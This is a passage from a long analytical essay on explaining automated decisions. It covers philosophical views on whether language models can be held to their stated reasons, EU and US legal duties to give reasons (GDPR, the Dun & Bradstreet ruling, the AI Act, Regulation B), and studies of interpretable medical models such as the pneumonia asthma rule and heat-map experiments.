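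Peters finds support in follow-ups to the choice blindness experiments, in which people defended a choice they had not made. When participants saw the same pairs of faces again, they tended to choose the face they had defended over the one they had originally preferred. In a study of political opinions, Strandberg and colleagues misled people about which side of an issue they had taken. Many then adopted the opposite view, and the change was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

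A tool such as LIME explains decisions made by a separate program, and its explanation does not change how that program will decide the next case. If the explanation names the wrong factor, as in Rudin's example of race, it will stay wrong until a person notices. Peters adds that if the tool could make the black box follow the stated rule, the court could use the rule and discard the black box. He also warns that people who read a model's reasons may trust them too much, because they assume the kind of commitment they would expect from a person.

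According to Peters, even intuitions that experts cannot explain may have a legitimate origin. A doctor may have learned a rule step by step, applied it for years and forgotten how to state it, yet her quick judgements still follow it. Peters acknowledges that her training may equally have taught her stereotypes.

The argument applies more to future cases than to past ones. If untidy hair led the judge to detain the 23-year-old and she wrote "flight risk", he gains nothing when she pays closer attention to flight risk next month. Peters also notes that people are seldom accused of inconsistency, and infers that they mostly live up to their reasons. This is weak evidence where nobody can compare the decisions. Most of Dhami's magistrates were inconsistent on repeated cases, and in ordinary work no one would have compared the two files. Commitment probably works best where colleagues check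 one another's decisions, as Peters himself expects.

### Can a language model keep to its reasons?

Unlike the pairs of programs that Peters discusses, a language model that writes its reasons before recommending detention is a single system, and its explanation can influence its decision. If it first writes that a missed hearing should not count when the defendant was in hospital, that sentence can change the recommendation, though it won't always.

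A commitment also has to last beyond one case. A judge who says on Monday that a hospital stay excuses a missed hearing will probably remember it on Thursday, and a lawyer can remind her if she doesn't. If the court clears the model's memory after each case, the model won't have Monday's reason unless someone saves it and adds it to the prompt. Developers could also train a model by penalising recommendations that conflict with its stated reasons. Guo and colleagues studied accuracy by training models to give explanations that matched their behaviour, whereas a commitment requires later behaviour to match the explanation.

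*Explainability Through Systematicity* argues that people should also want a model's reasons to form a coherent whole that relies on few principles. On this view, a principled justification for each output is not enough, because the model might use a different principle each time.

A court could test a model's stated reasons more thoroughly than a judge's, because a judge would remember the cases. If the model's explanation is that a hospital stay excuses a missed hearing, the court could run it on 200 files that contain both a missed hearing and a hospital discharge letter, then remove the missed hearing from each file and count how often the recommendation changes. If it almost never changes, the model's recommendations are consistent with its explanation, at least in cases like these.

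A model that passed this test would give defendants the predictability that Peters values, but it would not feel bound by what it had said or suffer from criticism. The developers and the court would have to keep it consistent and take responsibility when it wasn't. Language models therefore weaken Peters's argument that only people can be held to their reasons. The argument still applies to separate explanation tools and to any language model not trained or tested in this way.

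### Institutions and public reasons

The philosopher Maclure thinks it is a mistake to compare a single mind with a single network, because judges and officials work within institutions that can make up for their individual limits. In court, opposing sides argue their cases, the judge has to consider earlier decisions, and a higher court may review the result. Maclure also appeals to John Rawls's idea of public reason, which holds that those with public power owe citizens reasons that people with different values could accept. Maclure concludes that the law should require organisations to be able to explain and justify automated decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities.

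Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, replies that institutions can oversee models as they oversee doctors. Regulators can demand trials and check whether a tool is safe and effective, and professional bodies can say when to use it. Doctors have long prescribed lithium without knowing exactly how it works. On this view, public reason requires good reasons for allowing a tool and an opportunity to challenge them. Evidence that the tool works can provide those reasons even if its mechanism is unknown. Da Silva defends at least lower-risk opaque tools on these grounds, if they pass rigorous tests.

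This is a strong reply where results are easy to check. A hospital can often find out later whether a diagnosis was right, but a court that detains a man never learns whether he would have turned up for his trial. No experiment can establish how much risk justifies jailing him. He also needs to dispute the facts in his file, and good average results don't help him do that. Maclure's argument is therefore more persuasive for bail than for many medical tools. But it does not automatically favour human decision-makers, because institutions protect only those who can use them. Zerilli and colleagues point out that appeals are often limited, and that both judges and juries are vulnerable to prejudicial publicity.

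### Asking for a justification instead

Another proposal, close to Górski's, is to ask whether a model's decision is right instead of why the model produced it. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) distinguish the reasons that move someone to act (motivating reasons) from those that justify the action (normative reasons). They argue that tools such as LIME are meant to provide motivating reasons but fail to do so, and propose that people give normative reasons for a model's decisions instead.

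Babic and colleagues think that a reliable model whose decisions people can justify deserves trust even if nobody can explain how it works. Appeal courts already treat judges in roughly this way, since they do not try to find out whether a trial judge's past as a prosecutor was the real reason for her decision.

Babic and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that ranks patients for kidney transplants. It puts 50 white patients, all in their fifties and in poor health, ahead of 50 black patients in their twenties and in good health. Tom, one of the black patients, is in 57th place. He can object to this without knowing anything about the algorithm. To answer him, the people in charge would have to discuss how much he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and whether the queue treats racial groups fairly. Babic and colleagues doubt that a machine should do this moral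 reasoning. They think the case for requiring justifications is strongest for sensitive decisions and for those that allocate scarce resources, and they see no need to justify every automated stock trade.

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, define justifiability as an algorithm's ability to provide understanding of why its decision is correct. They argue that justifiability serves fairness, trust, planning and the ability to contest decisions better than transparency does.

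One of Babic and colleagues' own examples shows why this is not enough. They imagine an algorithm for allocating organs that is simple and fair, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They use the example to show that understanding an algorithm can destroy trust in it. But people would discover the rule by reading the algorithm, and would probably miss it if they looked only at how it allocated organs to patients of different races and ages.

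The comparison with appeals has a similar limit. Babic and colleagues accept that a higher court would care about evidence of a bribe, however good the trial judge's stated reasons were. So the real cause of a decision matters at least when it is improper, and someone has to be able to look for it. Even if a court could justify detaining people with the 23-year-old's record, it would still need to check that the network had not raised his score because of his surname.

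### What people and models have in common

Zerilli's team is right that a defendant should get the same kind of explanation whether a person or a model decided his case, and that the standard should rise with the stakes. But a court can ask for more from a model when it buys and audits one, because it can rerun the model, record every calculation, inspect the design and have someone correct it, often at a reasonable cost. It can't do the same with a judge, partly because it lacks the means and partly because she has a right to privacy. For example, it may not read her diary to find out what she thinks of young men. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention this right in a footnote as a possible further reason for a double standard. Models can raise privacy problems too, since their training data may include other people's records.

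| | Likenesses | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The causes of a decision can be hidden in both | Researchers with full access can record and change a model's calculations, but not a judge's thoughts |
| Repeatability | Judges and language models may both answer the same case differently on another day | A court can clear a model's memory and change one fact, while a judge remembers the case |
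| Commitment | Both can give a reason and later depart from it | Criticism can hold a judge to her reasons, but developers or the court must hold a model to its reasons |
| Variety | Judges differ from one another, and so do models | People share a long history and familiar faults, while a new model may fail in ways nobody expects |
| Scale | A supreme court's ruling and a popular score can both affect millions | Most judges' mistakes stay in their own courts, while a shared score repeats its mistakes everywhere |
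| Responsibility | People have to answer for the decision in both cases | A judge answers for her own decision, while designers, sellers and users share responsibility for a model's |
| Privacy | Inspecting either may expose confidential information | A judge has a right to privacy, while a model has none, though the people in its training data do |

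## What reasons does the law require from people and from automated systems?

Legal duties to give reasons usually require an official to state grounds that somebody else can review. An appeal court, for example, checks a judge's stated reason against the file and the law, and does not normally ask what she was thinking when she decided. Lawmakers have written separate rules for automated decisions, most extensively in the European Union, and their requirements are slightly different.

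### What officials have to write down

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the EU's own administration to give reasons for its decisions. English law has no general duty of this kind, but statutes and the courts' rules of fairness often impose one. In *South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004), the council complained that a planning inspector had given inadequate reasons for allowing a woman to keep her mobile home on protected land. The House of Lords upheld the inspector's decision. It held that reasons can be brief and need not cover every consideration, but a reader must be able to understand why the official decided as he did and what he concluded on the main disputed issues.

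Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), American courts judge a federal agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision, not by better ones its lawyers think of later. But in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court disapproved of questioning the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had reached a decision, and noted that judges cannot be questioned in that way either. Officials are therefore bound by their stated reasons, much as Peters thinks people are in ordinary life, but courts seldom test whether those reasons caused the decision.

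Courts do look at what caused a decision when there is strong evidence that the stated reason is a pretext. In 2019 the Supreme Court reviewed a plan to ask about citizenship in the census. The Secretary of Commerce said the answers would help enforce voting rights, but internal documents showed that he had wanted the question from the start and that his department had looked for another agency to request it. The Court found the stated reason contrived and sent the decision back.

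The law does not require reasons for some decisions. A jury in a common-law country normally announces only its verdict, and American federal rules, with a few exceptions, bar jurors from testifying about their deliberations to challenge it. In 2017, the Supreme Court added an exception for cases where a juror makes clear that he relied on racial stereotypes to convict. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted verdicts without reasons as long as the accused can understand why the jury convicted him. The indictment, the judge's directions and the questions put to the jury can explain this. They were not enough in Taxquet's case, because only four of the 32 questions concerned him and none referred to specific circumstances that would have explained the verdict.

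Juries are a weaker precedent for opaque models than defenders of those models might suggest, even though a jury is about as close to a black box as the law allows a human decision-maker to be. Lawyers for both sides argue over the evidence in front of the jurors, and a judge controls what the jurors may hear. A person turned down by a bank's software gets neither protection.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

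The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to be told what consequences to expect.

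Companies might have avoided the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having one company produce a score and another act on it. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) prevented this in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. The rule would still not cover a decision by a bank employee who really weighs the score against other facts.

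Lawyers also disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears in the preamble, in a passage about safeguards, but not in Article 15 or Article 22. The CJEU answered the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

### Ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, because her credit standing was too poor according to an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a company that sells credit scores. When CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this result, the company gave her a score and said it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. It refused to say more, citing trade secrets.

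An Austrian federal court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already complied. CK went to court again. This time the judges asked an expert what she would need. The expert listed the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert said the company should also supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

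The Vienna court had a particular reason to want a check, because the information Dun & Bradstreet had given CK showed that her credit was very good, while the actual profiling had classed her as unable to pay €10 a month. The company apparently hadn't explained the calculation that lost her the contract.

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and why it produced its result. The court derived the content of this right from its purpose, which is to let people express their view and contest the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so the explanation has to be faithful. It must also be concise and easy to understand, which rules out a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. A company is not excused from this duty because its system is complicated.

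CK must be able to tell which of her data the system used. The judges suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. This is close to the "minimum change required" of Barceló and colleagues, so even a company with a black box could supply it. A letter might say, for example, that CK would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. That explanation alone could leave out other important changes. The data listed by the expert included her sex, and a company that chose which change to report would be unlikely to choose that one. The company's duty to say which data it used makes this omission harder, because CK would at least know to ask about it.

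A company cannot refuse access outright to protect a trade secret. It has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, so the list of comparable scores might be shown only to a judge. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. CK therefore has a right to a faithful explanation, but she may have to rely on the authority or court to check that it is faithful.

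### The AI Act and its moving dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that can make a system high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring, education and parts of law enforcement. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes the current text.

Article 13 sets out the duties of the company that supplies a system to the organisation using it (the "deployer"). The system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups. Zhou and Danks thought users need roughly this information. Suppliers must describe a system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", so the supplier of an opaque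 network could probably comply if its instructions were good.

*Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then has to explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right therefore covers cases in which a person made the final decision, which Article 22 of the GDPR can miss. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that the right doesn't extend to safety systems for infrastructure such as road traffic and water supply. It also doesn't apply where another EU law already provides the same right.

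In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of this, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026.

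The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But it did postpone the provision that classifies systems as high-risk. A working paper from the Council of the EU, written while the change was still a proposal, concluded that no system counts as high-risk until that provision applies, although Article 86 "may already apply". So the right is formally in force in December 2026, but it is hard to see who could use it before December 2027.

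The amended Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the rules start only if their design later changes significantly. Public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A bank that keeps using an unchanged system from 2026 apparently would not owe its customers an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR could still require one.

### Why an American lender refused credit

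In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her.

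The same standard applies whether a loan officer or a scoring system makes the decision. The reasons given for an officer's decision must relate to facts the officer actually reviewed. A scoring system's reasons must be factors it actually scored, even if the applicant cannot see their relevance, as in the commentary's example of the age of an applicant's car. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

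The commentary accepts more than one way of finding the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for everyone who applied. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for length of residence and 20 for her existing debts. If people who only just passed average 15 and 22, she falls furthest short on residence, by 5 points against 2. If all applicants average 16 and 30, she falls furthest short on debts, by 10 points against 6. A letter citing either reason would be lawful, but the two would lead her to fix different things. Shapley values also depend on the choice of baseline.

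Each of these rules amounts to a demand for a particular kind of interpretability:

| Rule | What someone must provide | For whom | For what use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official's duty to give reasons | A justification that others can review | The person affected and the reviewing court | Appeal or judicial review |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A faithful explanation in plain language | The person affected | Putting her view and contesting the decision |
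| AI Act, Article 13 | Enough transparency to interpret the output | The organisation using the system | Using the output appropriately |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected | Deciding whether and how to challenge it |
| Regulation B | The factors that actually counted most | The credit applicant | Spotting errors or discrimination, and applying again |

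None of them requires a model simple enough for a person to work through, or one whose internal workings researchers have mapped.

### One standard or additional duties?

Regulation B is good evidence for Zerilli and colleagues' view that people and models should meet the same standard of explanation. An applicant who is turned down needs to know what to dispute, whether a loan officer or a program made the decision, and lenders have worked under a common rule for decades. The explanation that CK is entitled to also resembles the one the planning inspector had to write, since both can be short but must cover what mattered to the decision. If the law required much more of models alone, some lenders might go back to loan officers, whose reasons are harder to test.

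The European consumer organisation BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that deployers should have further duties to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain. It also argues that explanations should help people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, so that they can complain to the authorities.

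The proposal to give explanations without waiting for a request is sensible, because people who don't know a system was involved are unlikely to ask. American lenders already have to send either their reasons or a notice of the applicant's right to them. Expecting people to detect biased data from a letter is less realistic. CK could hardly have judged the quality of Dun & Bradstreet's data from a few paragraphs about her own score. An authority that can see the documentation is better placed to do that. The Omnibus lets bodies that enforce equality law obtain such documents through the regulators that supervise AI systems.

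CK's case is the best argument for additional duties. A court reviewing the planning inspector's decision could compare his reasons with the file he used. CK's refusal came from one company and her score from another, which had a commercial interest in disclosing little. The explanation she received did not match the result, and nobody could have discovered the mismatch from the explanation alone, however well written it was. The letter to a customer can be as brief as an official's reasons, but the company should also have to keep the customer's data and the version of the model that scored her, so that a regulator or a court can run the model again.

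## When does a medical model need to be interpretable?

Legal rights to an explanation mostly help people dispute decisions that have already been made. A patient whom a hospital wrongly sends home may die before she can do so, so somebody has to find a medical model's faults before doctors rely on it. The best-known example of such a fault comes from research on pneumonia.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model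 gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so random guessing scores 0.5.

The researchers also tried a program that learned readable rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but they noticed a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. That was true in the data, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. Without hospital care, asthmatics are at much higher risk. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit could have sent asthmatics home because earlier asthmatics had survived in intensive care.

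The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, for example by retraining the networks without asthmatics, but they could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women might also have received more aggressive treatment, which would make pregnancy look protective. The researchers judged the networks too risky even for a clinical trial and chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct that by changing the weight for asthma.

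### What the curves revealed

Two decades later, Caruana and his co-authors returned to one of the pneumonia datasets with a model that was both readable and accurate. The data covered 14,199 patients, about 11 per cent of whom had died, and described each with 46 facts. The model was a generalised additive model with some pairs of facts added:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g converts it to log odds, a scale on which separate effects can be added. β₀ is the starting value, each fⱼ is a curve for one fact about the patient, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid for two facts together, such as age and cancer. Training determined the shapes of the curves and which ten pairs were useful to include. A doctor can see from every curve how much risk each value adds.

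An average risk of 10 per cent corresponds to log odds of about −2.2. Being under 50 subtracts about 0.25, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If everything else about a patient is neutral, her total is about −1.45, which converts to a 19 per cent risk of death.

The table compares the AUC of this model with that of four others. The second task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home.

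| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The readable model did best on pneumonia, and on readmission it practically tied with boosted trees, which combine many small trees. The comparison did not include a new neural network, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a 2017 talk, reports that on the pneumonia data the additive model was as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s.

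The asthma pattern appeared again, but this time it was visible in the graph. The researchers could remove the term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. They also found two similar patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no values in that range. Whoever prepared the data had apparently treated all those rates as normal and entered them as zero.

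Testing the model on held-back patients could not have exposed the asthma rule, because those patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients. Asthmatics among them also died less often, so the rule would have made the test predictions more accurate. Correcting the rule would probably lower the model's test score slightly but make the model safer to use.

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a similar discovery in a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. One of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest. This predictor works as long as priests mostly visit the dying, but the model could make wrong predictions in a hospital where they visit everyone.

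A readable curve exposes a mistake only if someone knows enough medicine to find it suspicious, and a curve that agrees with medical opinion can still be wrong. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves, like the weights in Lipton's flu example, depend on which other facts the model includes. The readmission model had over 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to study closely, so the researchers listed the terms that mattered most for each patient. For one patient with a 93 per cent risk of readmission, the list began with 40 hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. A doctor can use such a list, but it would not reveal a faulty term that mattered only for other patients.

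### London's case for testing

The philosopher Alex John London argues that in medicine, whether a model works matters more than whether anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They have also harmed patients by relying on convincing explanations. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much of a cancer patient's breast as possible because they had a plausible theory that this would stop the disease from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

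London therefore wants researchers to test models as they test treatments, preferably in trials that measure patient outcomes. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes him calling a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". His reason is that less accurate models lead to more missed diagnoses and needless tests. Patients may agree with him. The paper cites a study of citizens' juries whose members were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

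London also draws a different lesson from the asthma rule, which is that hospitals should use a model only for the exact decision on which researchers have tested it. The model correctly predicted how likely a patient was to die with the usual care, but the researchers wanted to know how likely she was to die without it. Correcting the asthma term would not fully solve this problem, because other patients' outcomes also depended on treatment that the data did not record. London thinks even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous outside intensive care if the data had included treatments.

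He is right that the data did not fit the question. But the researchers noticed the mismatch because they could read the model's rule, and a trial would have revealed it only by putting patients with asthma at risk. Adding treatments to the data might not have helped much. If nearly every patient with asthma went to intensive care, the records would contain too few who did not for any model to learn how such patients fare without it. Inspecting a model before a trial therefore complements testing it in one.

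### Do models travel as well as drugs?

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) objects that London's comparison with drugs fails when a model moves to another hospital. Doctors often assume that a drug trial's results will hold elsewhere if the trial included the relevant kinds of patient, though philosophers of science dispute how far this is true. But a model can become less accurate even at another hospital in the same city, because that hospital uses a different camera or labels data differently. Grote cites a model that detected diabetic eye disease better than eye specialists during development. When a hospital in Thailand used it, the model could not grade many images because they were taken in poor lighting.

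Models can also succeed in tests for bad reasons. Researchers who examined networks that detected Covid-19 on chest X-rays found that many relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. Testing them on X-rays from elsewhere might have exposed this. London already recommends testing models on several datasets and checking them again as conditions change, so this objection weakens his position mainly where hospitals have too little data for such tests.

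Hatherley and his co-authors apply a point like Buijsman's to medicine. They argue that a model's effect on patients' health depends on what doctors do with its advice. People often reject advice from a system they consider opaque, even when following it would improve their decisions. So a slightly less accurate model that doctors understand could do more good than a more accurate one they ignore. This is possible, but Hatherley and his co-authors do not establish how often it happens. The argument also depends on doctors using the interpretable model well.

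Grote thinks the most promising answer to these problems is to use models that are interpretable by design. He distinguishes a strong form, such as a regression or a small decision tree, from a moderate form that builds readable parts into a neural network. He thinks the strong form is unlikely to match the best networks at reading scans. His main example of the moderate form is a network for mammograms that compares suspicious regions with typical examples it has learned from images that radiologists marked. A doctor can see which region the network examined and which earlier cases that region resembled.

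On the same kind of measure as in the table above, the radiologists scored 0.91 at judging which lesions were cancerous, and the network scored about 0.84. Grote points out that nobody had shown how much the readable parts reduced accuracy, or whether they helped doctors make fewer mistakes. If an unrestricted network performed much better, hospitals would have to weigh that against the risk of an unexpected failure. Grote would choose the model whose behaviour is better understood and more stable. That is reasonable when the difference in accuracy is small, but for a common cancer even a small difference could affect many patients.

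### Do explanations protect doctors from a bad model?

Doctors who use neural networks to read scans often see a saliency map, or heat map, which colours the parts that most affected the prediction. If the colour falls on the wrong part of the body, they should be able to tell that there is a problem. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether doctors notice such problems.

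The study randomly assigned 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to two groups. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Everyone first saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions. One group also saw heat maps with the predictions. In three of the six cases, the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. That model's heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

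Without AI, the participants were right 73 per cent of the time. The table gives the change in percentage points when they had help.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heat maps recovered only about 2.3 of the points lost to the biased models, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a modest benefit is possible, but heat maps fell far short of cancelling the harm. The study's participants worked from written cases, and doctors who can examine a patient and order more tests might catch more mistakes.

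Rudin objects that such maps do not show how a model uses what they highlight, which may help explain the result. A coloured patch over a lung could mean that the network detected fluid, or that it responded to something irrelevant in the same place. Grote also cites experiments that compared heat maps for trained networks with those for networks with random weights. Some methods often produced much the same map for both, so those maps could not have shown what the trained network had learned.

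Other studies have found little benefit from heat maps even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with a model's predictions and 88.5 per cent when a heat map was added, but the last increase was not significant. In another, 97 clinicians rated a type of heat map as easy to understand and trustworthy. Such ratings measure plausibility, and the clinicians in the Michigan study may have found their heat maps just as plausible.

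Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who studies machine learning in medicine, and her co-authors warned in 2021 that current explanation methods offer false hope to anyone who wants reassurance about a decision for one patient. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems instead. The Covid-19 networks show why this can work better. A doctor may dismiss colour on a shoulder in one X-ray as an accident, but an auditor who sees it in hundreds of X-rays has found a fault. The auditor can confirm the fault by covering the shoulders and running the network again.

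### The American rule on independent review

American law makes a doctor's ability to check a system's advice part of the test for whether the system escapes regulation. Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace of a heartbeat.
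2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives her recommendations.
4. It is meant to let her "independently review the basis" for those recommendations, so that she does not rely mainly on them.

*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, reports that the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026. The FDA issued another version on 29 January. That version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026), is not legally binding. It recommends that developers state the software's purpose, the patients it is for and the information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and tested it, so that doctors can judge whether the data represent their own patients. The output should identify missing or unexpected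 values for the individual patient. For example, a pneumonia model that followed this advice would have to flag a missing heart rate instead of silently treating it as zero.

None of this requires a simple model. The guidance lists machine learning among the methods a developer may describe, and its recommendations apply however complex or secret the software is. It does say that doctors will understand a recommendation more easily if they can see how the logic applied to their patient. But as with Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, a company could probably satisfy much of the guidance by documenting a black-box model well.

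The urgency of a decision matters more to the FDA than the complexity of the model. The agency does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the advice. It is also concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions, which gets worse under pressure. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 revision removed most of the language that made urgent uses fail the third criterion automatically, and added urgency to the discussion of the fourth. A tool that helps an emergency department decide within minutes whether to admit a woman with pneumonia would therefore probably remain a regulated device, even if every curve in its model were readable.

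The networks in the Michigan study would not qualify for the exemption either, because they analysed X-rays, but their results show a gap in the fourth criterion. It specifies that a health professional should understand the basis of a recommendation so that she can rely on her own judgement, but not how to test whether this works. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test usability. It would be more useful to give doctors some deliberately faulty recommendations and count how many they reject.

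### What the patient, the doctor and the hospital need

A specified claim for a medical model would include such a test. The table lists claims for three people or bodies that might depend on the pneumonia model.

| Person or body | Question | Use of the answer | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Why do you recommend this for me, and what are the risks and alternatives? | Agreeing, refusing or correcting her medical history | Patients can explain the advice in their own words and notice a planted error in their history |
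| Treating doctor | Has the model missed or misread something about this patient? | Following or overriding the prediction | Doctors with the explanation reject more faulty advice than doctors without it, and no more sound advice |
| Hospital | Which patterns does the model rely on, and for which patients does it fail here? | Approving, correcting or restricting the model | Reviewers find planted faults like the asthma rule, and a local trial shows that patients do better |

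Suppose the model gives the woman with asthma a low risk, and her doctor suggests treating her at home. The patient needs to know that the doctor considers her pneumonia mild, what could go wrong, when to come back, and that a model contributed to the advice. Grote thinks that asking patients to interpret graphs or statistical summaries burdens them too much, and wants the doctor to act as a mediator. A doctor who decided without a model would owe the patient the same reasons, risks and alternatives, but not an explanation of how aspirin works or how the doctor's brain had weighed the symptoms. A doctor who uses a model has one more duty, to tell the patient how well it performs for people like her.

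The doctor can keep that duty only if she knows the answer, and she needs to see when the model is wrong about her patient. If the model listed asthma as lowering this woman's risk, a doctor who read the list carefully would probably object. The Michigan experiment is a reason to test this rather than assume it. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes one way to test it.

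In the insulin titration framework study, clinicians saw a model's suggested doses with explanations in which the contributions of the facts had been randomly shuffled, and they were not warned. If clinicians are just as confident with shuffled explanations as with real ones, they are not using the explanations to check the advice.

A colleague who gave a second opinion would be expected to answer the treating doctor's questions, such as "Did you allow for her asthma?" The colleague's answer might be wrong, since doctors often misjudge what influenced their own decisions, but the colleague could reconsider the case when asked. The treating doctor could test the model by removing asthma from the patient's record and checking whether the predicted risk rises. This would expose the faulty rule in seconds, provided that the doctor thought of asthma and the hospital's software allowed the change.

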